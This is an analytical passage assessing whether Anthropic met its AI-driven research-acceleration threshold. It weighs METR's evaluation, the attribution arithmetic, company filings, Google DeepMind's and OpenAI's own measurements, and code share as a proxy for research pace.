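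The other sceptical explanation is that Anthropic was late to a change in training methods. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. The best scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. That rise came almost entirely from OpenAI, which had started to use large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. Anthropic's own scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic may simply have sped up a year later for the same reason as OpenAI.

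This is a strong objection, because OpenAI's history shows that a laboratory's pace can double without much help from AI. METR's finding that the change in Anthropic's trend looks lasting does not answer it, since OpenAI's change lasted too. In METR's own account, other factors caused much of the speedup in late 2025 and AI causes most of it now. For that to be true, the boost from the other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could have happened, because a new training method often yields its easiest gains first, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did.

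Future scores could help explain why Anthropic's index began rising faster. If Anthropic merely caught up on a training method, the index should keep rising in a straight line at the new slope. If AI is driving the progress and each model speeds up work on the next, the line should get steeper. If the AECI had the same original trend and scatter as the ECI in the earlier example, a further 50% rise in pace would be visible after about five and a half months. Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run, which may delay the answer.

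### The two readings of attribution

On the total-pace reading, a 1.9-fold rise is just short of a doubling. On the AI-alone reading, METR's figures imply a factor of about 1.7, though METR did not publish that number. AI's 80% share of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, and adding this to the old pace of 1 gives 1.72. Treating the causes as multiplying each other gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. Subtracting AI's 0.72 from the present pace instead leaves 1.18, which makes AI's multiple 1.9 / 1.18, or 1.61.

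The table uses the multiplying version to show how AI's own factor changes with the other assumptions.

| Total pace | If AI explains 50% | If AI explains 80% | If AI explains all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 times | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 times | 1.38 | 1.67 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 times | 1.70 | 2.34 | 2.9 |

AI alone more than doubles the pace only at the top of METR's range, and only if AI explains most of the acceleration. If AI's share is 80%, the total pace must rise about 2.4-fold for AI alone to account for a doubling.

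Anthropic's policy requires less than this, because AI only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. Even Tadepalli's figure of just under half would probably qualify. The dispute over AI's share therefore matters less for whether Anthropic met its threshold than for predicting future progress, since progress that comes mainly from more chips or a new training method is less likely to be self-reinforcing.

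### The November filings

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR worked on its assessment, so some of Anthropic's statements about acceleration appeared in documents for investors. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Rijo reported on 3 November that an amended version contained new text on AI safety, and Cotra quotes that week's filing, in which the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for acceleration. METR published its assessment on 5 November.

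On 10 November, in a further amendment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The company also admitted in its November filings that it had recognised the acceleration late.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest new model, did not place that model over the threshold. This is compatible with the November determination, because the acceleration test also counts a doubling that the company only expects. But Anthropic's obligations apply to "highly capable" models, so it matters which models the determination covers.

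Cotra had concluded four days earlier, from METR's report and the wording of the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks the report is the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz agrees that the situation is grim but was not surprised, because people inside the laboratories had been warning about it for some time. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is modest evidence in METR's favour, since its staff were not trying to confirm what they already believed.

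Both writers point out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches extremely capable AI within about a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the step the extrapolation depends on most.

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, was more cautious. Brinsa quotes a post in which McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

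### Scoring the Anthropic case

| Step | What Anthropic and METR have | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Define the outcome | A doubling of the pace of aggregate capabilities | Mostly done, with no set duration and some doubt about the baseline |
| Specify the proxy | The AECI | Partly done, because the result depends heavily on the analysis |
| Show cause | Compute records, interviews and redacted evidence | Weak in public, with no published experiment |
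| Replicate | One change of pace at one company | Not done |
| Check transfer | Results on well-specified tasks | Open |
| Decide | Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress | Reasonable, though outsiders can't check the forecast |

The choice of baseline could change whether Anthropic is judged to have crossed its threshold. METR compared the current pace with the average over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at double the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest sustained rate in that period was 20% above the average, a pace of 1.9 times the average is only about 1.6 times the fastest rate. Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic had crossed the threshold holds only if the two baselines are close or progress keeps accelerating.

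Replication is the weakest step. METR has published an assessment of this kind for only one laboratory. OpenAI's change of pace in 2024 is the most similar event elsewhere, and it happened without much AI assistance. Counting it as a second data point weakens the case for AI as the cause. Anthropic could get better evidence from staged internal releases, starting with its next model.

Transfer is the step from tasks that a computer can grade to the rest of research. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's own tests two weeks after the assessment, under a title about how the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Those tests cover public models, so they can't show how well Anthropic's strongest internal model chooses experiments. A laboratory could double its pace on well-specified tasks while its models contributed little to deciding what to work on.

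Although METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions, Anthropic decided what the public could see. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR did not endorse this reasoning. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

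Anthropic's concern is real, because a description of which methods had sped up its research could help competitors do the same. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction each reason explains. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but prefers a redacted report to none, and thinks Congress should subpoena the full version. A narrower remedy would be to have a second evaluator with the same access check METR's conclusions. That would give the public a test of METR's judgement without revealing anything to competitors.

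Anthropic's decision is easier to defend than the evidence for an observed doubling. It acted on a forecast when its best estimates were close to the threshold, which is how a provisional trigger should work. But outsiders should be able to check the forecast later. Anthropic showed METR predictions of a future model's results, and it could leave a dated copy with METR and agree to publish it once the details are out of date. If the next models then fell well short of those predictions, outsiders would know that the determination had been a false alarm.

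### Google DeepMind's October report

Google DeepMind published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, during METR's work at Anthropic. The company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published by Decrypt that month, reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon had scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

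AI's share of the coding work had meanwhile grown quickly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), citing the same document, reports that AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (around 75%) rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed a person to guide the AI repeatedly or do some of the work.

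The company's October verdict is hard to test because its framework doesn't quantify a substantial speed-up. A steady index is also only limited evidence against one. With the earlier example figures for the ECI, a 50% acceleration takes about ten months to detect, so it could easily go unnoticed in five or six months of steady scores. And code that AI wrote in September could hardly have affected a model that Google released in October.

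A laboratory's total pace could also stay steady because AI makes up for a slowdown from other causes, as in the earlier example of the constrained laboratory. Neither company's acceleration test would catch that case.

### Code share as a proxy

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, and heavily AI-assisted changes reached 91% at Google DeepMind the same month. One company estimates that its pace has nearly doubled, while the other sees no change. The two shares measure different things, and two laboratories are far too few to estimate a trial-level R². But if both companies' accounts of their pace are right, anyone who had treated a 90% share as a trigger would have reached the same verdict on both and been wrong about at least one.

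The changes at Google DeepMind from April to September support the same conclusion. Code share roughly doubled while the index stayed on its trend. Because the index lags, this is weak evidence against code share as a proxy, but it is not evidence for it.

AI's share of a laboratory's code is a poor guide to how fast its research is moving, because the share can rise whether or not the laboratory produces more code. Suppose it rises from 44% to 91%, so that people's share falls from 56% to 9%. If people write as much code as before, the total must have grown about sixfold, but if the total is unchanged, AI has only replaced typing that people used to do. AI's share also can't rise above 100%, so it will barely move over the next few years, whatever happens to research.

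A count of code would separate those two cases but not show whether the code was useful. Kwa (2026) inferred from Anthropic's eightfold rise that researcher uplift exceeded 2, but had to assume that new lines of code were as good as old ones. Google DeepMind's figure for human guidance is more informative than either measure because it concerns who makes the decisions. If the 88% fell to 40% over the next year, we could reasonably expect the pace of research to change. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its estimate that Claude led 26% of research and development work in August. Neither company has shown how its measure relates to pace.

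Several explanations could account for the contrast between the two companies, and more than one may be true:

- Anthropic may really use AI to better effect in research. Its staff may delegate whole experiments, while Google DeepMind's staff still steer most changes.
- The indices may differ more than the laboratories do. Each company chose its own tests, and METR's estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4 when it added other developers' models.
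- Anthropic's slow stretch before late 2025 gave it a low baseline. Google DeepMind may have had its own burst of progress earlier, so that a similar present pace looks steady.
- Google DeepMind may be a few months behind. Its heavy use of AI coding is recent, and any effect on its models would come later.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave the last explanation some support by calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors, and notes that Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

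The two statements may not conflict. AI could be a major factor in progress that continues at the old rate, particularly if other sources of progress are weakening. The October report also covered an earlier period. Launch frequency is another proxy that nobody has validated, and it can rise without each year's improvement getting any larger, for example when a laboratory launches several versions of one design.

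The audiences differed as well. A safety report that found a large speed-up could bring new obligations under the company's framework, while an interview about rapid launches would not. This difference doesn't show that either statement was wrong, but it is a good reason to ask Google DeepMind to repeat the October measurements in the spring, with the same index and the same definition of a steady rate.

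OpenAI published its own measurements on 18 November. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) groups them into inputs, such as how much staff use AI agents and how researchers spend their time; process, such as research activity and researchers' opinions; and outputs, which include lines of code changed, experiments and an OpenAI version of the ECI. Reporting all of these together is better than publishing a code count alone, because readers can see whether a rise in inputs is followed by changes in process and outputs. All three companies now track capability with an internal index. If they ran their indices on one shared set of private tests, an outside evaluator could check whether their paces differ as much as their reports do.
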